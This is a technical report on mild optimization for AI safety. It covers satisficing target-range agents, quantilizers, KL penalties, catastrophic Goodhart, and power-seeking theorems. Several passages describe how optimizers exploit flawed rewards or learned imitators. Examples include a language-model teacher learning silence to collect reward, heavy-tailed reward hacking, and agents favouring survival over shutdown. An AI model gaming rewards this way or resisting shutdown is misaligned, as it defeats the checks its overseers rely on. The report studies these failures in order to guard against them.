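The actual algorithm leaves room for more moderate actions. With a single measured quantity, it works like this:

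1. The agent picks a candidate action by any method, including at random.
2. It gives that action a target of its own. If the current target lies within the action's limits, the action keeps it. Otherwise, the action gets the nearest limit.
3. If the candidate's target is too low, the agent picks a counteracting action whose target is too high, or the reverse.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current target.
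5. It carries out the chosen action, observes the new state, and passes on a target for the remaining steps.

If the two actions have targets e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub>, and the current target is e, the first action needs this probability:

$$p = \frac{e_2 - e}{e_2 - e_1}$$

For example, suppose a fleet owner wants an average of four pink cars after two days. On the first day, the painter can use either a brush or a sprayer that breaks half the time.

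| First-day action | Cars painted on day one | Cars possible on day two | Limits on the expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brush | 1 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Sprayer | 7 if it works, 3 if it breaks | 0 to 4 if it works, 0 if it breaks | 5 to 7 |

The painter can't reach four cars with the brush, so the brush's target is 3. It can't average fewer than five with the sprayer, so the sprayer's target is 5. The formula gives p = (5 − 4)/(5 − 3) = 1/2, so the painter tosses a fair coin to choose between them. If it uses the brush, it paints two more cars on the second day and finishes with three. If it uses the sprayer, it does nothing on the second day and finishes with seven or three, with equal probability. The average is ½ × 3 + ¼ × 7 + ¼ × 3 = 4.

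If the owner had wanted six cars, the sprayer alone would have been enough, because six lies within its limits. But the painter would then need a rule for the second day that depends on whether the sprayer had broken. The algorithm keeps the target at the same relative position between the limits:

$$\lambda = \frac{e - Q_{\min}(s,a)}{Q_{\max}(s,a) - Q_{\min}(s,a)}, \qquad e' = V_{\min}(s') + \lambda\,\bigl(V_{\max}(s') - V_{\min}(s')\bigr)$$

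Here s′ is the new state and e′ is the target for what remains. Six is halfway between five and seven, so λ is ½. If the sprayer works, the painter aims halfway between zero and four and paints two more, for a total of nine. If it breaks, the total stays at three. The average is six, which matches the target. The method works in general because an action's limits are averages over the states that might follow it, so aiming for the same relative position in each state preserves the average.

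The guarantee covers only the average. In the first example, the painter never finishes with four cars. How far individual results stray from the average also depends on how the painter assigns targets to actions. Suppose it should produce one pink car over two days and can paint at most one per day. If each action keeps the target whenever it can, as in step 2, the painter always finishes with exactly one car. If each action's target instead sits at the same relative position between that action's limits, the painter paints a car each day with probability one half. The average is still one car, but the painter finishes with none a quarter of the time and two another quarter of the time.

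A target range works much the same way. For each action, the agent copies the range, shifts the copy to fit within the action's limits, and shrinks it if necessary. The copy is never wider than the original, so the average over any mixture of actions still falls inside the range.

The shrinking has a useful side effect, observed by Dima and colleagues: it can turn an agent that starts as a satisficer into one that avoids maximizing in more situations. Suppose the owner asks for an average of at least six cars. Since seven is the highest possible average, the range is 6 to 7, which is what a satisficer would accept. If the sprayer works, the agent centres its new range three-quarters of the way up and aims for between 9.5 and 10.5 cars, although it could paint 11. An ordinary satisficer would accept 11.

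The algorithm also handles several measurements at once, in which case the target is a region instead of a range. In one example, the agent should buy a total of ten apples and oranges for at most one euro each. At every step, the agent considers a freely chosen action and several that counteract it, then makes the free choice as likely as the region allows. The calculation stays manageable as the number of measurements grows, although for one part this has been tested numerically but not proven.

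Measuring several things helps because plans with very different possible outcomes can have the same average. A plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a billion pink cars produces one car on average. The designer can exclude it by measuring the probabilities of events and requiring, for example, at least a 95 percent chance of exactly one pink car and at most a 1 percent chance of more than one. The table applies the different rules to four invented plans.

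| Plan | Highest chance of a pink car | Chance of at least 0.95 | Average of 0.9 to 1.1 cars | Limits on both events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tin of paint, 0.97 chance of one car | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Fill the galaxy with pink cars | Chooses | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| One-in-a-billion chance of a billion cars | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Demolish the street to protect one pink car | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

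The two-sided rules exclude the galaxy, which is progress. But all the rules that accept the tin also allow demolishing the street, because they measure only cars. An upper limit on the probability of success, like the approval band in the committee proposal, wouldn't prevent this, since the agent could demolish the street on most days and do nothing on the rest.

### Choosing among the plans that qualify

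To address such plans, the SatisfIA team lets the agent choose its candidate actions by how safe they seem. The agent has room to do this because a target range typically has a great many solutions, whereas a maximization goal usually has one or very few. It still meets the target because the counteracting actions correct the average.

One criterion that Dima and colleagues suggest is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried, or if it malfunctioned. In bits, the formula is:

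$$H(s) = \log_2 \sum_{a} 2^{H(s,a)}$$

H(s, a) is the largest amount of uncertainty that could follow action a. In a room with two switches, each with one fixed effect, the agent can only choose which switch to press, so H is 1 bit. In a control room with 1,024 such switches, H is 10 bits. An agent that prefers low values of H would stay out of the control room, even if it didn't intend to press anything. Other criteria in the paper favour a total that varies little, or behaviour close to a trusted default.

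Strictly minimizing any of these scores would bring back the original problem, because the agent would search for flaws in the safety criterion. The paper instead recommends making safer actions more likely without making them certain:

$$P(a) \propto \exp\Bigl(-\beta \sum_j \alpha_j\, g_j(a)\Bigr)$$

Each g<sub>j</sub> is a safety score (lower is safer), and α<sub>j</sub> is its weight. β sets how strongly the scores influence the choice. When β is zero, the agent ignores the scores, and when β is very high, it almost always takes the action with the lowest total score. Part of the hope is that a random action is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful way".

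Good criteria are hard to find. The SatisfIA team considered an agent that should collect 14 apples in a week and can pick at most six a day. One simple criterion discouraged targets near the limits of what was possible, which led the agent to pick six apples on each of the first two days. Another discouraged extreme daily amounts, but the agent picked nothing for four days and then had to pick six on each of the last two. The agent applied both criteria only one step ahead, and the team concluded that useful criteria would have to take later actions into account.

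The formal guarantee therefore covers hitting the target. The protection against demolishing the street comes from criteria that have no such guarantee, and it works only if at least one of them can detect a harmful plan.

### Whether every agent maximizes something

When Heitzig presented this work online, one reader objected that the idea of an agent that doesn't optimize anything is incoherent. If an agent's preferences are consistent enough that nobody can take everything it has through a cycle of trades, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that some utility function describes them. The reader asked whether a paperclip maximizer that paused for one second in every hundred would count as a non-optimizer.

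Heitzig replied that maximizing is a process. A maximizer starts with a function, searches for its highest point, and then acts on the result. By contrast, anyone can take a finished program P, which returns the output P(x) for the input x, and construct a function that it appears to maximize:

$$f(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = P(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every deterministic program, even a pocket calculator, maximizes its own version of f. We therefore can't infer from this how a program picks its output or what it would do if it were more capable. Heitzig thinks the danger comes from choosing behaviour by searching for the maximum of some objective.

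This seems right as far as it goes, and the fleet painter example is another reason to accept it. An expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers a coin toss between two plans to both plans, because the toss is worth the average of the two. The painter with a target of four does prefer the toss, since it can average four and neither the brush nor the sprayer can. No utility function over the final number of cars describes that preference. A reader could object that such an agent can be exploited and that a sufficiently capable one would fix this in itself. Heitzig responds to that kind of argument by saying that inconsistent preferences lead to exploitation only if the agent acts on them automatically.

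To find the upper limit of what it can achieve, however, a SatisfIA agent has to calculate the policy that would maximize the total. It then follows that policy only if the target requires it. The agent's choice of actions is not maximization by Heitzig's definition, but the agent has still done the planning that a maximizer would do.

### Whether language models hold a target

The SatisfIA agents have their targets built into the algorithm, whereas a language model usually gets its target from a prompt and nothing in its design forces it to stop once it reaches that target.

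Some researchers consider two-sided goals, where too much is as bad as too little, the natural choice for AI. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Roland Pihlakas argues for goals modelled on homeostasis, the way living things keep quantities such as body temperature within a healthy range. Such a goal alone doesn't make a system mild, because a maximizer would still try to become ever more certain of staying in range. But a system that can't stay within a simple range at all has a more basic problem.

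*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model ran ten times in each of four text-only simulations, for 100 steps per run. At every step, the model received the rules, the full history and its latest scores, then replied with how much to consume.

In the homeostasis simulations, the model had to keep a level near a target of 100 while random changes pushed it up and down. Consuming raised the level, and nothing the model did could lower it, so when the level was too high, the model had to wait. The model earned one point per unit consumed. Whenever the level was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost ten points for each unit of that distance.

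With one level to control, both models largely succeeded. With two independent levels, both models repeatedly drove one of them far above its target, often after managing both well for many steps. In the most extreme run that the paper prints, GPT-4o mini controlled level A throughout while level B ran away:

| Step | Amount of B consumed | A's distance from target | B's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
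| 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 5 | 3 | 33 |
| 35 | 35 | 6 | 418 |
| 47 | 85 | 2 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 325 | −6 | 10,984 |

Under the scoring rules, the model earned 325 points at step 99 for consuming B and lost 109,840 for having too much of it. The run ended with B 10,978 above its target. In a milder case, the same model kept both levels in range for about 40 steps and finished with one of them 227 too high.

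Another simulation rewarded the models for building up two stocks evenly, with diminishing returns on each. Both models tended to build up one stock and neglect the other. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with 110 and 120 units and finished with 1,076 and 154. A hint in the prompt about the need for balance improved the results but didn't eliminate the failures.

These patterns resemble runaway optimizers, as Pihlakas and Kuriakose say, but the models weren't maximizing their scores, since the runaway behaviour lost them an enormous number of points. In the extreme run, the amounts consumed mostly rose by five at a time (20, 25, 30, 35), which looks more like a model continuing a number pattern. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list such self-imitation as a possible explanation, along with a learned tendency to treat more as better and difficulty keeping track of several goals, but they don't decide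 between them. Running the same simulations without the history of past actions, or without points for consumption, would help distinguish these explanations.

It is also unclear how often the failures happen. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same experiments, that averages would hide the failures because each run goes wrong at a different step and either level may be the one that escapes. The paper therefore prints selected runs and gives no failure rates. The post adds that a model usually doesn't recover once it has flipped. The paper's February 2026 revision still covers only two models, both from 2024 and far weaker than current ones, so it is poor evidence about what today's models would do.

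Running out of memory probably didn't cause the failures, which began long before the history filled the models' context windows, the amount of text they can take in at once. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a similar result from Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending machine business for more than 20 million tokens, or pieces of text. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs, and these failures had no clear connection to when the context window filled up.

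Overshooting also occurs in more ordinary work. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* that models with a search tool often keep using it when this doesn't improve the answer. The extra searches waste computation and can make the answer worse by bringing in irrelevant material.

Models can also fall short of a goal, which is easy to mistake for mildness. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compared how models performed on separate subtasks with how they performed when a larger task required the same skills. Most models could estimate a block's height reasonably well from noisy measurements, but did much worse when the estimate was part of a larger task. A painter with this weakness might stop after one car because it had lost track of the job. A simple check would be to ask for three cars, since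 a system that aims for a target should then stop at three.

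## Staying close to trusted behaviour: quantilizers and their limits

Many plans can meet a threshold or fall within a target range, and the agent still has to pick one. Under the behaviour criterion, a source that people already trust largely determines that choice, because the system's actions must stay statistically close to the source's. If the source is an ordinary human painter, the base distribution gives the probability of each action the painter might take.

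If a system stays close to trusted behaviour, nobody has to list everything it mustn't do. Human painters don't demolish streets, so a system that behaves much like them is unlikely to either. But a system that copied them exactly would be no better at the job. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a compromise between copying a trusted source and maximizing a utility function.

### How a quantilizer chooses

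A quantilizer needs a utility function, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and a base distribution γ, which gives each action a the probability γ(a). It then works like this:

1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. It keeps actions from the top of the ranking until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last action would take the sum past q, it keeps only as much of that action's probability as fits.
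3. It picks one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probabilities it kept.

Apart from any action that straddles the cut-off, this gives:

$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With q = 1, a quantilizer simply copies the trusted source. As q approaches 0, it turns into a maximizer, though one confined to actions that the source might conceivably take. The table shows four invented plans for painting a car pink. (The first line is rather unfair to human painters.)

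| Plan | Chance of a pink car | Human painter | Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the galaxy with pink cars | 0.99999999 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Primer and two careful coats | 0.999 | 0.009999 | 0.019998 | 0.9999 | 0 |
| One tin of paint | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| One hurried coat | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The human painter succeeds about 90 percent of the time, the first quantilizer 97 percent and the second 99.9 percent. The second quantilizer gets nearly all the benefit of maximizing but fills the galaxy with cars only once in 10,000 tries.

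### The guarantee

That last figure is an instance of a general limit. Let c(a) be any cost that action a might have, as long as it is never negative. Nobody needs to know what c is. Since no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution:

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_\gamma[c]$$

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted base distribution. For a disaster, let the cost c(a) be the probability that action a causes it. With q = 0.01, a disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution has at most a one-in-10,000 chance under the quantilizer.

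Taylor worked on quantilizers as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI that is meant to reduce cancer rates and could do so by giving people another fatal illness. A flawed utility function might rate this plan highly, but a quantilizer would be unlikely to choose it if it had a very low probability under the base distribution.

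The proof does not depend on how capable the quantilizer is. A more capable one predicts results better and so ranks the actions more accurately, but the limit on each action's probability stays the same. The test, like a limit on bits, can also be applied to a committee as a whole. If a committee always settles on the same plan, it passes the test for q = 0.01 only if the trusted source would choose that plan at least one time in a hundred.

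### Hidden costs and the choice of q

Another way to understand quantilizers is to imagine an adversary. The designers know that the trusted source's actions have hidden costs that average at most k, but not which actions carry them. The adversary sees how the agent chooses, then places the costs where they will do the most harm without exceeding that average. Against a maximizer, the adversary puts all the cost on the one action the maximizer will take. The galaxy plan has a base probability of one in a million, so its hidden cost could be a million times k.

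To keep the expected cost below k/q whatever the adversary does, an agent must give every action a probability of at most γ(a)/q. If some action exceeded that limit, the adversary would assign all the cost to it. Among rules with this guarantee, none has a higher expected utility than filling the highest-scoring actions up to the limit, which is what a quantilizer does. A comment on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* calls this result the important part of Taylor's work, because developers already keep language models close to a base model.

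Penalizing unusual actions isn't enough for the guarantee. Carey (2019) points out in *When to use quantilization* that an agent that subtracts such a penalty from each score still takes the single best action, and the adversary can put all the cost on that action. The quantilizer is protected because it chooses randomly among many actions.

Designers can also use the adversary to set q. At worst, a quantilizer's true value is its expected utility minus k/q. For the painting plans above, this gives the following results.

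| Average hidden cost under the human painter, k | Copy the human (q = 1) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.901 | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| 0.00001 | 0.902 | 0.971 | 0.998 |

The stronger quantilizer does slightly worse than the human when the hidden cost is larger, but it does best of the three when the cost is smaller. A quantilizer can safely optimize harder when its proxy is more reliable.

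In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen develops this idea into a method. The AI learns human values from examples of behaviour that people have scored, and represents its uncertainty as a distribution over many utility functions. The designers check its predictions on examples it hasn't seen, which gives an upper limit, called a generalization bound, on its average error in ordinary situations.

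Gillen considers every way of choosing that reweights the base distribution by some function L, and defines q as the average of L under the base distribution divided by its maximum. For a quantilizer, L is 1 above the cut-off and 0 below it, which gives the usual q. The 1/q guarantee holds for every such L, because no action's weight exceeds the maximum. The AI's error can therefore grow by a factor of about 1/q at most when it departs from ordinary behaviour. Let G(p) be the set of utility functions that remain possible given that larger error. The AI should pick the distribution over policies, p, that does best in the worst of these cases:

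$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\; \min_{V \in G(p)}\; E_{\pi \sim p}[V(\pi)]$$

Here a policy, π, is a complete rule for behaving. The answer is often a quantilizer. Sometimes it also leaves out the highest-scoring policies because their scores are too uncertain.

The title of the post refers to how accurately the designers must describe their values. A maximizer searches everywhere, so its learned values have to be right even in bizarre situations that no training example covers. A softer optimizer needs accurate values only in ordinary situations, as long as it is unsure elsewhere. Gillen expects this to be much easier to learn, since a rule as simple as "be less certain the further a situation is from the training examples" might be enough. Designers could then give an AI a single task, such as running an experiment, without first describing all of human values.

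This argument is good as long as the bound is correct. A bound that is too loose mostly makes the AI less useful, because the AI is then more cautious than necessary. For example, Gillen mentions a theoretical bound of about 16 percent on the error rate of a program that reads handwritten digits, when the true rate was about 1.8 percent. Applying a bound measured on one kind of behaviour to another kind is more dangerous, because the AI would then optimize harder than is safe given its values.

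One reader replied that almost any way of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem, so optimality alone proves little. Gillen agreed, but argued that this problem, how to avoid selecting actions because the proxy overrates them, is the one designers want solved. Another reader observed that the method limits the damage from Goodhart's law without eliminating it, and Gillen accepted this too.

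### Hidden benefits

The guarantee assumes that hidden effects are only ever harmful. Carey works out which rule gives the best guarantee under other assumptions.

| Hidden effects of actions | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| May be very bad but never good | Quantilize, with q depending on the scores |
| May be very good, while losses have a known limit | Maximize or copy, depending on the limit |
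| May be very good or very bad | Copy the trusted source |

To explain the last row, suppose that 1 in 100 of a person's ordinary actions eventually does a billion dollars' worth of unforeseen good, and another 1 in 100 does a billion dollars' worth of unforeseen harm. The two effects cancel, so the person's actions do no net harm on average. But a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might keep exactly the harmful actions.

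Small actions can have enormous consequences over many years, so this is less contrived than it may sound. Carey considers the last row the right model for an AI with a fully general, autonomous job. Quantilizing might suit narrower tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough, and where the person's behaviour and the stated utility function together cover everything important. In 2019, Carey thought it unclear whether any realistic, important task met these conditions.

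### Repeated choices

The guarantee can also be expressed in bits. The KL divergence from the base distribution is the average of log₂(Q(a)/γ(a)) over the quantilizer's choices, and this ratio never exceeds 1/q. Therefore:

$$D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, \gamma) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{q}$$

With q = 0.01, a quantilizer departs from the base distribution by at most 6.64 bits. Gillen's rough intuition is that a quantilizer with q = 0.001 and human behaviour as its base is about as capable as the best of a thousand people.

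But this limit applies to a single choice. A system that makes ten independent choices with q = 0.01 can multiply the probability of a particular sequence of actions by 100 at each step, or by 10<sup>20</sup> (66.4 bits) in total. A disaster that requires ten specific steps, and that the trusted source would cause once in 10<sup>20</sup> tries, could become certain.

In a smaller example, a system plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The base distribution treats all numbers as equally likely, and q is 1/8. If the system quantilizes each game separately, it always names two numbers above 0.875. If it quantilizes the pair, it may name any two numbers that add up to at least 1.5. Suppose the hidden cost arises only when both numbers are above 0.875. Quantilizing the games separately then has 64 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and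 quantilizing the pair has at most 8 times that of the base distribution.

Quantilizing the whole plan restores the guarantee but leaves much less room for improvement at each step. If a system with q = 0.01 spread its departure from the trusted source evenly over ten steps, it could make its preferred actions only about 1.6 times as likely at each step. Over a thousand steps, the factor would be about 1.005, which is hardly different from copying. The system could instead depart only at a few important steps and copy the trusted source at the rest.

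Designers could instead assume that the hidden harms of separate steps add up, in which case ten quantilized choices would do at most 100 times as much harm as ten ordinary ones. This assumption can fail badly. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share every minute, with a coin toss as its base distribution. Another computer might record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, then run the record as a program after a million minutes. No trade is more than twice as likely as in the base distribution, but a suitable sequence of trades could spell out the code of a hostile AI. Quantilizing each trade independently wouldn't produce that sequence, but the additive assumption gives no reason to rule it out.

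Gillen suggests building a plan one action at a time, taking the earlier actions into account, so that the finished plan still comes from the right distribution over whole plans. This would work if the calculation were exact. A commenter replied that a space of policies can rarely be split up exactly, so approximations might bring the problem back.

### Best-of-n sampling and training with a penalty

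Language models provide a natural base distribution, since they assign a probability to every possible answer. Developers often improve a model's answers with best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n drawn, so the probability of choosing it is at most n times its probability in the base model. Best-of-100 therefore has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

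The two methods are not identical. If there are no ties, a short calculation gives best-of-n this divergence from the base model:

$$D_{KL} = \log_2 n - \frac{n-1}{n}\log_2 e$$

For n = 100, this is 5.2 bits, compared with the quantilizer's 6.6. The best of 100 answers ranks at the 99.0th percentile on average, and the quantilizer's pick at the 99.5th, as we would expect from Taylor's optimality result. For short answers, a developer could easily build an approximate quantilizer by drawing 1,000 answers, ranking them, and picking one of the top ten at random.

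Developers also train models to score highly, usually with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If r(x) is the reward for answer x, π<sub>0</sub> is the base model and π is the trained model, the training maximizes:

$$E_{\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

β sets the strength of the penalty. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain, the best possible solution is the base model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

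$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

A quantilizer also reweights the base distribution, but its weights are only 0 or 1. Under the exponential rule, an answer's weight keeps growing with its reward, so there is no fixed cap on how much more likely an answer can become unless the reward itself is capped.

A limit on KL divergence is therefore much weaker than a quantilizer's guarantee, even when the two allow the same number of bits. KL divergence is an average, so a system can make one rare action vastly more likely as long as it changes little else. In an original calculation for this report, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise the probability of a disaster from one in a million to at most one in 10,000. A system limited only to 6.64 bits of KL divergence can raise it to about 38 percent.

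### Extreme errors in the reward

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when a KL penalty can prevent the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found when they optimized against an imperfect reward model. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

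$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

They prove that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy reaches any average reward one likes while staying as close as one likes to the base model in KL divergence. The trick is to pick a huge reward, t, and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t. This adds about c or more to the average reward, but the divergence is only about:

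$$\frac{c}{t} \log_2 \frac{c/t}{P(U > t)}$$

For example, suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, and let c be 10 and t a million. The policy departs from its normal behaviour once in 100,000 tries and gets a reward of over a million each time it does. This raises the average reward by at least 10, while the policy diverges from normal behaviour by only roughly 0.0004 bits. If the probability were e<sup>−t</sup> instead, so that the tail was no longer heavy, getting the same gain this way would mean a divergence of about 14 bits.

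When the error is heavy-tailed and the true value isn't, such a policy gets an enormous reward while having no more true value than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A quantilizer with a fixed q can't do the same, because the policy in the example multiplies the probability of an extreme reward by 10<sup>13</sup>. But quantilizers are still vulnerable to heavy-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues also study agents that choose at random among options above a reward threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of the base model. Shrinking q would then bring no benefit and would keep weakening the guarantee against hidden costs.

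The results are much better if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, because the true value can then rise without limit as the KL penalty weakens, assuming it has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models to see which case applies. The scores for 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for sequences that got unusually high rewards from the larger reward model. A policy that used the best one they found 1 percent of the time would depart from the chat model by about 19 bits but raise average reward by less than 0.03. The trick therefore worked very poorly on these models. However, the search covered only a tiny part of all possible sequences, and both reward models were small even by 2024 standards.

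Light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't produce the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent. In their example, answers of average quality have noisy scores and all other answers are scored perfectly. Very strong selection then picks average answers whose errors raise their scores, even though the noise is light-tailed and averages zero. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

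Capping the reward prevents the catastrophic case but may introduce a new error. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose comparing the situations that two policies reach instead of their individual actions. According to Kwa and colleagues, KL divergence has the same weakness when designers use it to compare situations.

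### When the base distribution is learned

In the examples so far, the designers know exactly how the trusted source behaves. In practice, they would probably train a model to imitate people, and the model would have to guess what people would do in situations its training data doesn't cover. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how an optimizer could exploit those guesses.

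An idealized imitator assigns weight to every computer program that could have produced the observed human behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. One program describes the human correctly. A slightly longer one describes someone who acts just like the human until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues the highest possible reward. Both programs fit the observed data equally well. If the second is 50 bits longer, the imitator gives it at least 2<sup>−50</sup> times the weight of the first.

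An agent under a KL limit can wait for the event and then switch to the second program. The switch uses about 50 bits of that limit once, and the agent can then maximize its reward for the rest of its existence without using any more, even though the human would never have behaved that way. More training data helps little, since some simple event will always be new. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

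They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model. In a simulated conversation, the agent played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. The unmodified model played the student and also served as the base policy for the teacher. The teacher's policy could diverge from this base policy by a total of either 14 or 29 bits over a 256-token conversation.

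With the larger budget, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the program that scored the replies treated silence as neutral, giving it half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which more silence was a natural continuation and added almost no divergence. With the smaller budget, the teacher was silent less reliably. Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred the unmodified teacher to the smaller-budget teacher 85 percent of the time, and to the larger-budget teacher 89 percent of the time.

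In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, the silences were at least as frequent, even though the average divergence per token was lower. A low average is therefore weak evidence that a model's behaviour is still normal. The experiment shows a model using a modest budget to settle into behaviour that human teachers would hardly ever show. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

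Replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance can make things worse. Total variation distance adds up the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. An optimizer limited by this distance makes only reward-maximizing actions more likely, even if the imitation is perfect. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the base policy gives zero probability.

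A quantilizer that chose a plan for its whole existence would be better protected against the 50-bit program, because multiplying a probability of about 2<sup>−50</sup> by 100 still leaves it below one in ten trillion. But its guarantee would be relative to the imitator. If people would never cause a certain disaster but the imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, the quantilizer may have a one-in-10,000 chance.

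Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps every model of the human that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, so one model is enough to make an action unlikely. Where the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the real human. The agent also needs help less often over time. But nobody yet had a practical way to build such an imitator, and a group of trained models would be a safe substitute only if it covered every important possibility.

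### Power-seeking without maximizing

The argument for mildness assumes that a system is less likely to seize resources or resist shutdown if it optimizes less. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that many non-maximizing agents still tend to seek power, in the sense of keeping many options open.

They use the video game Pac-Man as an example. Suppose a game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man, or Pac-Man survives and gets either a cherry or an apple. An agent assigns utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the best outcome requires Pac-Man to survive, so a maximizer keeps him alive.

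A satisficer that accepts anything worth at least 3 chooses at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. If death is worth 0, as it is in two of the six orders, the satisficer always survives. Otherwise, it survives half the time. No order makes death more likely than survival, and the satisficer survives two-thirds of the time on average across the six orders, as often as the maximizer.

The general result depends on a property called retargetability. Suppose a set of outcomes, B, contains n copies of a smaller set, A. A decision rule is retargetable from A to B if, whenever some goal leads it to favour A, n different rearrangements of that goal lead it to favour B. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for such a rule, at least n times as many rearrangements of any goal favour B as favour A. An agent that is still running can usually reach many more outcomes than one that is switched off,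 so most rearrangements favour staying on.

The theorem covers maximizers, satisficers that choose uniformly at random among acceptable options, agents that take the best of k random options, and agents that minimize utility. If most acceptable plans involve keeping power, a satisficer that picks one at random will probably keep power too.

The proof of this result for quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution, in which every option is equally likely. Trusted human behaviour is nothing like this. An example constructed for this report shows the difference. Suppose the trusted source dies to the ghost 98 percent of the time and gets each of the two fruits 1 percent of the time, and let q be 0.5. The quantilizer then dies with a probability of 100, 98 or 96 percent, depending on whether it ranks death first, second or last. If death stands for accepting shutdown, this quantilizer nearly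 always accepts shutdown, whatever its goal.

The theorem also counts goals without showing which ones developers will give their systems. Turner and Tadepalli say they haven't proved that anyone will build a power-seeking AI, and note that an aligned AI might seek power harmlessly. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues more generally that theorems of this kind don't establish what the case for existential risk requires.

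Still, the theorem is useful for thinking about capability. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which an early learning algorithm never got out of the first room. No reward could make that algorithm go elsewhere, so it wasn't retargetable in this sense. A better algorithm can explore the whole level, so it can pursue goals outside the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that AI systems will generally become more retargetable as they improve.

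### When good results are rare

A base distribution drawn from human behaviour includes the harmful things people do. If one person in 10,000 would commit fraud to finish a task, and fraud scores well, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might commit fraud 1 percent of the time. Designers could remove known frauds from the data, but this works only for harms they recognize. Gillen proposes taking the base distribution from a human imitator, or at least from a set of policies whose results people can evaluate. Without such evaluations, designers would have no bound from which to set q.

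Quantilizers are harder to use for tasks that people almost never manage. Suppose that one in a million plans a person might try would cure a stubborn disease. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking such a plan. To pick one reliably, it needs a q of about one in a million, and the guarantee then allows a one-in-a-million disaster to become certain.

The disaster may still be unlikely, because a quantilizer preserves the relative odds from the base distribution among the actions it keeps in full. If disastrous plans that score as well as a cure are a thousand times rarer than real cures, a quantilizer with the right q picks one only about 0.1 percent of the time. But designers would have to know how often people come up with such disastrous plans, and a rate of once in a billion tries is too low to estimate from any realistic amount of human data.

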